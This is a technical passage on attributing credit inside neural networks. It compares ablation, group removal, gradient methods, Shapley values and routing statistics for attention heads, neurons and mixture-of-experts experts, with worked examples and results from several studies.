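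Ordinary ablations are also doses, but the researcher doesn't choose their size. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.67 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. The same ablation gives a dose of +1.67 on the false statement, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Replacing the activation with its mean over a dataset gives a dose near 0 on average, but sometimes far from 0 for individual pairs. These differences in dose might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat those experiments.

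They then measured how other components respond. They held the core at a given dose, swapped a second component's activation for its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much margin was lost. That loss, E, is the second component's contribution at that dose. It followed a straight line:

E = own + γ·λ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core is at its midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. With an own value of 1 and a γ of −3, for instance, a component lowers the margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 4 after a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ counterweights and those with a positive γ relays.

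Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the cores, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Since the test doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows a smooth, nearly linear response, but a gentle curve might fit just as well.

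*The Hydra Effect* shares the older view that a removal causes a later component to take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* likewise describes backups as dormant until a removal activates them. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the opposing components were active all along. For example, a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5 lowers the combined margin by 5.7 points in the intact model, but by only 1.0 after a full swap of the core. The neuron still opposes the right verdict after the swap, but its weaker opposition makes up for part of the loss. It supports the right verdict only at doses beyond a full swap, which are outside the natural range of activations.

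The models' parameters offer further support. The size of γ tended to be larger for components whose input weights align more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Researchers can calculate this alignment without running the model, so the connection exists before any ablation.

However, a straight line is weaker evidence of a counterweight than an opposing contribution in the intact model. In the four-module example, C is worth 48·(1 − b) points when B has strength b. This is a straight line with a negative slope, so C would count as a counterweight. But "dormant backup" describes C well, because it never lowers the score and contributes nothing while B is fully working. The line rules out a switch that stays off until B falls below some threshold, but C could still be redundant with B.

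The name movers seem to fall somewhere between the two views. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the law, all with negative slopes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backup heads together contributed 0.57 directly to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the three name movers were removed. Their contribution rose with each name mover removed. By this measure, the backups as a group were already helping a little in the intact model, rather than lying dormant or opposing the answer.

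Apart from the check on GPT-2 small, the dose study covers only one task and one answer token, and its law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their output weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere. They also did not test whole layers, where McGrath and colleagues observed the Hydra effect.

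### Removing components in groups

On both views of self-repair, removing a component can understate its influence. Suppose one component supplies 60 of 100 points, and the rest of the network makes up for 70% of its loss. Removing it lowers the total by only 18 points. If the other components supply the remaining 40 points and have no backups, the largest component's measured share is 18 of 58, or 31%, and it no longer appears to dominate.

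Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem when the aim is only to find the important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. This argument supports ranking components by their measured effects, but not using those effects to estimate each component's share of the total.

When modules fully back each other up, removing them one at a time can make it look as if none of them matters. If ten modules can each supply the whole answer, removing any one of them doesn't reduce performance, so all ten scores are zero and the shares are undefined. Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw something close to this with the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The model still did well on the Mary and John task when they removed any one MLP layer after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of those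 layers together.

The remedy is to remove components together. For a pair, the useful quantity is the interaction:

interaction = loss from removing both − sum of the losses from removing each alone.

In the four-module example, the interaction between B and C is 48 − 0 − 0 = 48. A positive value suggests that the two back each other up. In the variant where the network needs both, the interaction is 48 − 96 = −48.

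Testing pairs is not always enough, because if three components can each do the same job, removing any two of them does not hurt performance. The number of possible groups also grows very quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, which form nearly 19 million pairs. Testing every possible group is infeasible even for the smaller model.

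Researchers therefore have to sample or search, and the result can depend on which they choose. Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested whether their set of 26 heads included everything the model uses for the task. They compared the full model with a version in which only the 26 heads worked normally, after removing the same heads from both. When they chose the heads to remove at random or by type, the two versions performed similarly. When they searched for the worst case one head at a time, they found groups for which the gap between the versions was as large as 87% of the original margin.

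*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of the computation by starting from a group of components that researchers already believe is important. It removes that group, then measures how much the effect of removing each other component grows. It doesn't have to go through every combination, so the number of runs rises in proportion to the number of components. With the three name movers as the starting group, it separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. Other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depended on removing the name movers specifically.

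This test also shows that removing heads one at a time understates their combined effect. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each of the 11 heads separately. The method worked less well on other groups of heads. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing which group to remove first.

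Corrupting and restoring each component in turn is another check that takes little compute, and it needs no starting group. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend combining the two for this reason. In the four-module example, the check takes eight runs and exposes B and C, since corrupting either one loses 0 points and restoring either one gains 48. It doesn't show which components back each other up, but it narrows the list of groups to remove.

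The more components a researcher removes at once, the more of the damage may come from unfamiliar activations rather than the lost contributions. Removing a random group of the same size helps to separate the two causes, as does comparing several replacement values.

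## Dividing the credit: gradient attribution and Shapley shares

Removing components one at a time doesn't divide a network's output among them. In the four-module example, the losses add up to 52 of the 100 points, while the gains from restoring modules one at a time add up to 148. A credit rule is called complete if its scores add up to the whole output.

Real networks show the same mismatch. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs a shared expert and four routed experts on each token. They gave it factual prompts and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most likely predictions. With only the shared expert running in each layer, the figure was 3%. With only the router's first-choice expert it was 0%, and with both it was 82%, close to the intact model's 85%. Removing the shared expert from that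 pair lowers the figure by 82 points, and removing the routed one lowers it by 79. The two losses add up to 161 points, although the pair together scored only 82%.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a component's activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the rate stayed constant. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, whereas patching needs a separate run for each one.

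The same idea works for a pair of prompts. The score is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. Researchers call this attribution patching because it approximates activation patching.

In the four-module example, the answer score rises by 7 points per unit of A's strength and 45 per unit of D's. Small changes in B or C don't affect it, because b + c is 2 and the formula caps the sum at 1. Gradient times activation therefore gives 7 to A, 45 to D and nothing to B or C. These shares equal the losses from removing each module.

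*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this failure with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method gives no credit to the function's only input. The capped term in the example is this function with b + c in place of x.

Their solution is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual values x:

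IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

They designed it for inputs such as pixels, but the formula also works for components' activations. In the example, the baseline is a network with every module silenced, and all four strengths rise together from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, b + c is below 1, and the score rises by 48 points per unit of B or C. In the second half that rate is 0, so the average is 24. B and C therefore get 24 points each, while A still gets 7 and D 45.

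These add up to 100. In general, integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the actual values and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

In practice, a computer calculates the gradient at a limited number of steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 steps, while *MIB* uses five for language models. With five steps in the example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two fall in the first half of the path. B and C then get 19.2 points each, and the total is 90.4. A researcher who checks the total would notice the missing 9.6 points and add more steps.

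### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides the answer token's score among the terms of the residual stream. The last step of a transformer rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token. If the researcher holds the rescaling factor fixed, this step is linear, so each component has its own term in the answer's score:

contribution of component i = (output vector of i · answer token's direction) / rescaling factor.

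The answer token's direction is the part of the final matrix that produces that token's score. An expert's output vector includes the gate weight. The contributions of all the components, the original token vector and any constant terms add up exactly to the answer's score, and a single run of the model is enough to calculate them.

This is the direct effect from the previous section, so it credits information from earlier positions to the attention heads that carry it to the answer. The four-module example specifies the modules' effects but not their output vectors, so only D's direct contribution can be calculated, and it is zero.

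Li, Wang and colleagues use a related score for experts. They convert the residual stream directly into a prediction, with and without the expert's output, and record the gain in the log-probability of the right answer. This score is not complete, because probability is a nonlinear function of the token scores. Suppose two answers are equally likely and each of two experts adds 3 to the right answer's token score. Either expert alone raises the right answer's log-probability by 0.64, but both together raise it by only 0.69.

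### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for players to share a joint payoff. For a network, imagine starting with every component removed and adding them back one at a time in random order. A component's Shapley value is the amount it adds when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

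where V(S) is the output when only the components in group S are working, n is the number of components, and the sum covers every group that leaves out i.

In the example, A always adds 7 points and D always adds 45. B adds 48 if it comes before C and nothing if it comes after. B comes before C in half of the orders, so its value is 24, and so is C's. Integrated gradients gives the same result.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | D's share |
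|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removal | 7 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 52 | 87% |
| Gradient times activation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 52 | 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 24 | 24 | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Shapley value | 7 | 24 | 24 | 45 | 100 | 45% |

D still ranks first but no longer dominates. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.68 to 0.285, and the exponential of entropy is 3.42, so the credit is about as spread out as if 3.4 modules shared it equally.

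Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the rule by its axioms, which are properties that a fair division should have:

- The values add up to the total.
- A component that never changes the output, whatever else is working, gets zero.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every group get equal values.
- If the output is the sum of two scores, such as results on two tests, a component's value is the sum of its values for each.

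The Shapley value is the only way to divide a payoff among players, each either present or absent, that has all of these properties. Integrated gradients have similar properties but also depend on what happens when components are partly active. They correspond to the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, another method from economics.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Along the straight path x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that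 later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique, and they give other sets of axioms that single the method out. Axioms can therefore support either rule, depending on which ones a researcher accepts.

The Banzhaf index is a simpler alternative that averages what a component adds over all groups of the others, counting every group equally. In the example it also gives 7, 24, 24 and 45. The two measures differ if a third module can supply the same 48 points that either B or C can supply. Each of the three then has a Shapley value of 16. Its Banzhaf index is 12, because it adds something only when both of the others are absent, which is true of a quarter of the groups. The three indices total 36 rather than 48, so the Banzhaf index is not complete.

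### Votes and power

Political scientists use both measures to study voting bodies, where a member's power can differ greatly from its number of votes. A well-known case is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The economist Dennis Leech observes that the small countries look over-represented by these figures, since Luxembourg had a quarter as many votes as West Germany.

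A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. Textbooks therefore often describe Luxembourg as powerless.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this was true only when the Council was voting on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes also required at least four of the six countries to agree. France, West Germany and Italy together had 12 votes but still needed a fourth country, and Luxembourg's support was enough. The table gives each country's Shapley value under both rules, as a percentage of the total power to pass a decision.

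| | Votes | Share of votes | Power, 12 votes needed | Power, 12 votes and four countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 1.7% |

A gate weight is like a number of votes. An expert with a large weight may still have no influence if the other terms determine the answer without it.

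In voting theory, a dictator is a member whose support is both necessary and sufficient for a decision, and its Shapley share is 100%. A veto player is a member whose support is necessary but may not be sufficient. You can't tell from a veto alone whether a member dominates, because its share depends on what other support is needed. If six members must all agree, each has a veto and a share of only one sixth. If a veto player needs the support of just one of two other members, its share is two thirds.

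In the Qwen1.5-MoE experiment, the shared expert and the router's first choice were both nearly veto players. If the model scores 0% without either, the Shapley value divides the 82 points almost evenly, with 42.5 for the shared expert and 39.5 for the router's first choice.

A player that never affects the result is a null player, though many authors call it a dummy. Strictly, a dummy is a player that adds the same amount whatever the others do. In a yes-or-no vote, a strict dummy is either a null player or a dictator. In a network, the amount can be anything, so module D is a strict dummy even though it has the largest share.

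### What a share leaves open

As with the Gini coefficient, negative contributions make shares hard to interpret, and the counterweights in the previous section suggest that they are common. Negative contributions can still be useful to identify. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classified faces by gender. They calculated Shapley values for its filters, units that each detect one pattern across the whole picture, based on the network's accuracy on photographs balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

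Shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline in the four-module example sets every module to half strength. The baseline score is then 74, which already includes the full 48 points from B and C. Of the remaining 26 points, A gets 3.5 and D gets 22.5, so D's share is 87% and it dominates again. With a baseline of zero, modules get credit for being active at all, but with the half-strength baseline they get credit only for being more active than that. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline such as a black picture, but there is no equally obvious choice for the components inside a language model.

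Even with a fixed baseline, a share may not predict the result of any single intervention. The table shows three versions of the example's term that involves B and C.

| Term in the formula | B's Shapley value | Lost if B alone is removed | Gained if B alone is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48·min(1, b + c) | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| 24b + 24c | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 48·min(b, c) | 24 | 48 | 0 |

B's Shapley value is the average of the last two columns, so it is the same in all three cases, and an engineer can't use it to determine whether B is safe to delete. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general theorem. Any attribution method that is both complete and linear will, in some cases, do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input.

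### Shapley values for neurons and experts

The idea of treating the parts of a network as players came partly from neuroscience. In 2004 Alon Keinan and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates the contributions of brain regions or simulated neurons from the effects of many combinations of lesions. The method uses combinations because one region can compensate for the loss of another.

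Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to much larger networks, mainly Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Calculating the values exactly would require testing every possible group of filters, so they sampled random orders in which to remove the filters. They removed each filter by replacing its output with its mean output. They saved time by stopping each sequence once the network no longer worked, and by concentrating on filters that might belong in the top 100.

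Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, it took about twice as many removals to reduce the network to guessing. The Shapley ranking clearly identified important filters, but they were removed in groups, so the results don't show that any single filter has a large share of the credit.

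The Shapley values themselves also call for caution, because they partly reflect what a filter does in a badly damaged network. Removing the top 30 filters is enough to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing. By the time a random order has removed half of all the filters, about 15 of those 30 will be gone, along with thousands of others, so the network barely works for much of each order. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about applying the Shapley value to inputs, since many combinations would be unlike anything the network saw in training.

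*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) uses the Shapley value to choose which experts to delete from an MoE model. It treats the experts the router selects for a token as a coalition. The coalition's value is the number of times the router selected exactly that set on 25 sample prompts for a given task. To estimate how much one expert adds, the method subtracts a term based on how many of the observed sets contain the remaining experts.

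| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average over seven tests | 20% of experts removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Lowest usage frequency | 72.2 | 57.3 |
| Lowest gate weight | 73.4 | 59.3 |
| EASY-EP, an earlier task-specific method | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| SHAPE | 82.4 | 81.3 |

The intact model scored 82.9. SHAPE did far better than ranking experts by frequency, although both use only records of the router's selections. This suggests that knowing which experts run together helps. Part of the gain comes from letting the number of deleted experts vary between layers. With a fixed number per layer, SHAPE's average at 40% was 79.6.

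Its lead over EASY-EP is less secure because it comes almost entirely from one test of graduate-level science questions. The pruned model scored 67.7 on that test, nine points higher than the intact model. On the other six tests, the two methods' averages differ by only 0.2 points.

SHAPE's scores are also not Shapley values of the model's output, as Zhang acknowledges. They don't add up to the model's performance, and the method doesn't measure how an expert's output affects the answer. An expert that harms the answer would get the same score as one that helps if the router selected both in the same pattern. The algorithm includes a step that sets negative scores to zero, but it has no effect because the formula scales the subtracted term so that no score can be negative.

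Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measure interactions without the Shapley value in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*. Their method starts from the error that pruning causes and includes terms for pairs of experts. They show that REAP, one of the scoring methods that Ali and colleagues tested, is the special case that ignores those terms. When they deleted half the experts in three large models, their method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, against 2.42 for REAP. The advantage was greatest at high pruning rates, when pruning is most likely to delete an expert's backups along with it.

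### How closely gradients track patching

Gradient scores take much less computation than patching, so researchers want to know when the two agree. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared them on 100 pairs of prompts from the Mary and John task. They also tested their own method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with those from activation patching.

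| | Attention, ordinary gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, ordinary gradient | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Ordinary gradients usually tracked patching well for attention outputs but often failed to for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, their correlation with patching for MLP outputs was essentially zero. RelP did much better there, though both methods did worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

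RelP treats some nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant. For an activation function, the constant is the ratio of the function's output to its input, rather than its slope at that point. Using this ratio would also give B and C credit in the four-module example. The capped term turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, so the ratio is one half, and each module would get 48 × ½ = 24 points.

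This improvement has a theoretical drawback. RelP belongs to a family of methods that Sundararajan and colleagues criticise for breaking an axiom called implementation invariance, because the methods can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps. The objection is serious when the aim is to explain how a function depends on its inputs, but less so when the aim is to study the internal steps themselves. RelP's agreement with patching is also direct evidence in its favour.

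Agreement with patching is a limited standard, however. In the example, gradient times activation exactly matches the results of corrupting one module at a time, and both miss the 48 points from B and C. Taking the gradient at the silenced end of the path gives B and C 48 points each, which matches the results of restoring them. The choice of where to take the gradient also arises in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that two standard methods in *MIB*, when run with a single step, differ in which of the two prompts they use to calculate the gradient.

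*MIB* tests whether the scores identify a set of parts that work together. It keeps only the highest-scoring connections between components, which form a circuit, and replaces the rest with their activations on another prompt. It then compares how strongly the model favors the right answer with and without this replacement. One of its metrics averages the gap over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

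| Mary and John task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but far worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. This may be because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well in the competition based on the benchmark.

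The best results now come from a method that learns which components to keep. Arora and colleagues give every component a score, pick a random number k at each training step, and keep roughly the k highest-scoring components while replacing the activations of the rest. They then adjust the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer. They prove that the first adjustment is equivalent to a gradient attribution, so the later adjustments can be seen as correcting that attribution.

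In September 2026 their method led the benchmark's public ranking with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. This score uses *MIB*'s other metric, which rewards finding components that help the right answer. It is the average preference for the right answer that the kept components produce, relative to the intact model's, so an exact copy of the model would score 1. The kept components therefore favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because the method leaves out components that oppose that answer. This helps identify what supports an answer, but the result can't be read as a share of the whole. The scores the method gives to components only put them in order, and adding the same number to every score would leave that order unchanged.

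### Selection and gradients in Mixtral

Gradient scores can also make a network look far more concentrated than selection counts do. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, or 256 layer–expert pairs, and selects two experts per token in every layer. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, scored each pair in two ways, by how often the router selected it and by the average size of the loss gradient for the router's weights on that expert. Over 20 prompts, covering 80% of the selections took an average of 151 pairs for benign prompts and 154 for harmful ones, while covering 80% of the gradient scores took only 52 and 58.

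Much of this contrast is built into the comparison. Every layer makes the same number of selections, so each has exactly 1/32 of the total, and no expert can have more than half of its layer's selections. Reaching 80% of all selections would take 52 layer-expert pairs even if every layer always chose the same two experts, and 205 if usage were perfectly even. The gradient scores have no fixed total per layer, and they were highest in the last few layers. Rescaling them to give every layer the same total would show how much of the concentration is among experts within a layer and how much is across layers.

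The gradients are also taken with respect to the router's weights rather than the experts' outputs. They measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the routing, and taking their absolute value discards whether a change would help or harm. An expert could produce a large part of the answer and still have a low score if a slight change in its gate weight had little effect on the loss.

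## Why frequent use is weak evidence of influence

People often take a component's usage frequency as a sign of how much the component matters. A simple identity shows what this leaves out. If the effects of separate uses add up, then over a given set of inputs

total effect = number of uses × average effect per use.

A usage count measures how often a module runs, but not how much each run contributes. In the four-module example, module A runs on 70 tokens and supplies 7 points, or 0.1 per use, while module D runs once and supplies 45. Ranking the modules by usage puts A first because it ignores this 450-fold difference in effect per use.

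Inferring influence from usage takes several assumptions, and the example breaks all of them.

| Assumption | How the example breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each use matters about equally | A supplies 0.1 points per use and D supplies 45 |
| A component affects only the tokens on which it runs | D runs on the first token, but the answer comes at the end |
| No other component would have done the same job | B runs on 20 tokens, but C makes up for its loss |
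| The sample contains the inputs that matter | A random half of the tokens misses D's only token half the time |

### Uses of unequal size

Every layer of OLMoE selects eight experts per token, so the average usage frequency is the same in every layer. But Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert's output shifted the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. In Qwen1.5-MoE the ratio was about 40. Part of this difference may arise because residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth.

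Single experts can stand out even more. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that one expert's output in Mixtral-8x7B reached 5,600, while the next-highest expert reached only 302. These are peaks rather than averages, but a usage count goes up by one each time an expert runs, however large its output.

A component can run often without computing anything. LongCat-Flash, a large MoE model from the Chinese company Meituan, has zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged so that the model can use less computation on some tokens. Such an expert can have a high usage frequency, although it adds only a rescaled copy of a vector that the layer already had. Selecting it still affects the result, because an ordinary expert would otherwise have run in its place, but that effect comes from the router's choice rather than from anything the expert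 does.

Attention sinks show that attention weights can be misread in the same way. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.01, and 10% to another token whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.009, and the other token contributes one of length 0.1, which is more than 90% of the two lengths combined.

### Effects on other tokens

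Attention lets an expert affect predictions at later tokens on which it did not run, as the super experts' effect on the first token shows. An expert that ran only on the first token of each 2,048-token passage would have a usage frequency of 0.05%, but it could affect every prediction in the passage.

A usage study can miss such experts entirely. The table compares the super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Standing Committees that Wang and colleagues list for its early layers. They number the layers from 1, but the Super Experts study may number them from 0, so the last column shows the committee for the next layer.

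| Layer in the Super Experts study | Super expert | Committee if both count from 1 | Committee if that study counts from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 114 | 119 |
| 2 | 92 | 119 | 38, 40, 80, 93 |
| 3 | 82 | 38, 40, 80, 93 | 34, 84, 120 |

No super expert is on a committee under either numbering, so the committee lists would not have identified the three experts whose removal ruins the model's reasoning. This is probably because the committees come from routing at the last token of each prompt, while the router favours the super experts at the first token. The result doesn't show that the router avoids super experts, because with 128 experts per layer and such short committees, two unrelated lists would rarely overlap anyway.

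For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the comparison depends on how the two studies number the layers. Expert 38 is the only committee member in layer 5 in one study and a super expert in layer 4 in the other. If the layer numbers differ by one between the studies, these are the same expert, and it is both heavily used and highly influential in that layer.

### Experts that others can replace

A component can also run often and have large outputs without being needed, because another would have done just as well. Li and Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, found this on a large scale after training Qwen3-30B-A3B further on mathematics. Before training, they scored each expert by the average size of its weighted output on mathematical text and identified the lower-scoring half in each layer. During training, this half's share of the router's selections rose from 25.7% to 41.6%.

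Li and Liu then rescored the trained model's experts and deleted the lower-scoring half in every layer. Average accuracy on six mathematics competitions fell from 37.85% to 37.73%. They estimate that the deleted half, which may differ somewhat from the half they had tracked, received roughly 40% of the selections. The model could therefore do without experts it had used this often, as long as the router could choose others.

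The way the model was trained affected how replaceable its experts were. In a second copy, Li and Liu replaced the low-scoring half with slightly altered copies of the other experts before the same training. This model scored 43.01%, and deleting the lower-scoring half of its experts afterwards lowered its score by 5 points. The two models had the same number of experts and ran the same number on each token, so comparing those counts would not reveal the difference.

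### Rare specialists

An expert may also be used rarely because the inputs that need it are rare. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, tested whether a model can do without its least-used experts. Their default method ranked experts by how often the router selected them, and they kept the top three quarters in each layer. In a separate test, they kept all the experts but ran one fewer on each token. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and for a version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite trained for coding.

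| | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| All experts kept, one fewer run per token | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Least-used quarter deleted | 64.5 | 69.4 |

He et al. conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the models need. The evidence is clearer for GPT-OSS-20B, which lost only 1.9 points when it ran one fewer expert but 13.4 points when the least-used quarter of its experts was deleted. The DeepSeek model seems fragile in general, since it lost 5.9 points just from running five experts instead of six. Nearly half of its total loss after the deletion came from one test of grade-school math problems, GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 49.0%.

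These results show that the least-used experts matter, but not that they matter as much as the others. Testing that would require deleting a random quarter of the experts, or the most-used quarter, and comparing the damage.

### A causal audit of routing statistics

Engmann and colleagues tested more directly whether frequent use indicates influence, by checking if statistics of this kind predict the effect of removing an expert. They ran OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on Wikipedia text. For every expert in the layers they tested, they calculated four numbers over the whole text: its usage frequency, its mean gate weight on the tokens that selected it, the typical size of its activations, and how much those activations varied. Only the first is a usage count, but engineers use all four to decide which experts to delete.

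The test went as follows.

1. Pick a token and find the routed experts that run on it.
2. Set the output of the expert with the highest value of the statistic to zero, and record how much the loss rises for that token's prediction.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the one that has the lowest value.
4. Subtract the second rise from the first.

If the statistic identifies important experts, the difference should usually be positive. Engmann and colleagues repeated the test on 200 tokens for each of the 60 combinations of four statistics, five layers and three models. They report each result as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across tokens. With 20 tests per model, some would look significant by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They also required the result to hold in a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme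 tokens.

None of the 60 combinations passed. The largest effect, a d of 0.222 for the variation of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, met the first requirement but not the second.

As a control, they ranked the same experts by gate weight on the token being tested, instead of by an average over the whole text. The table gives d values for this control and for usage frequency at five layers, from the first MoE layer to the last.

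| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, usage frequency | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| OLMoE, gate weight on the token | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, usage frequency | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, gate weight on the token | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, usage frequency | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
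| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gate weight on the token | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Only one control result met the threshold of 0.01, which was corrected for five tests per model. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the expert with the highest gate weight did more harm than removing the one with the lowest (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). Engmann and colleagues take this as proof that 200 tokens were enough to detect a real effect. However, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.019, so the result would have failed the double requirement they applied to the other 60 results. The effect size is also barely larger than the 0.222 they dismissed as noise.

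The audit could easily have missed weak effects. With 200 tokens, d must reach about 0.22 to meet the threshold of 0.0025, and a true effect of 0.1 would produce a d that large only about one time in twenty. The full results offer some evidence of weak effects. The size of an expert's activations has a positive d in 14 of its 15 combinations, with an average of 0.065. The average is 0.079 for the gate weight on the token and 0.032 for usage frequency. If the combinations were independent, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 1 would occur by chance about once in a thousand. They may share tokens, so this evidence is only suggestive, but the effect looks weaker for usage frequency than for activation size.

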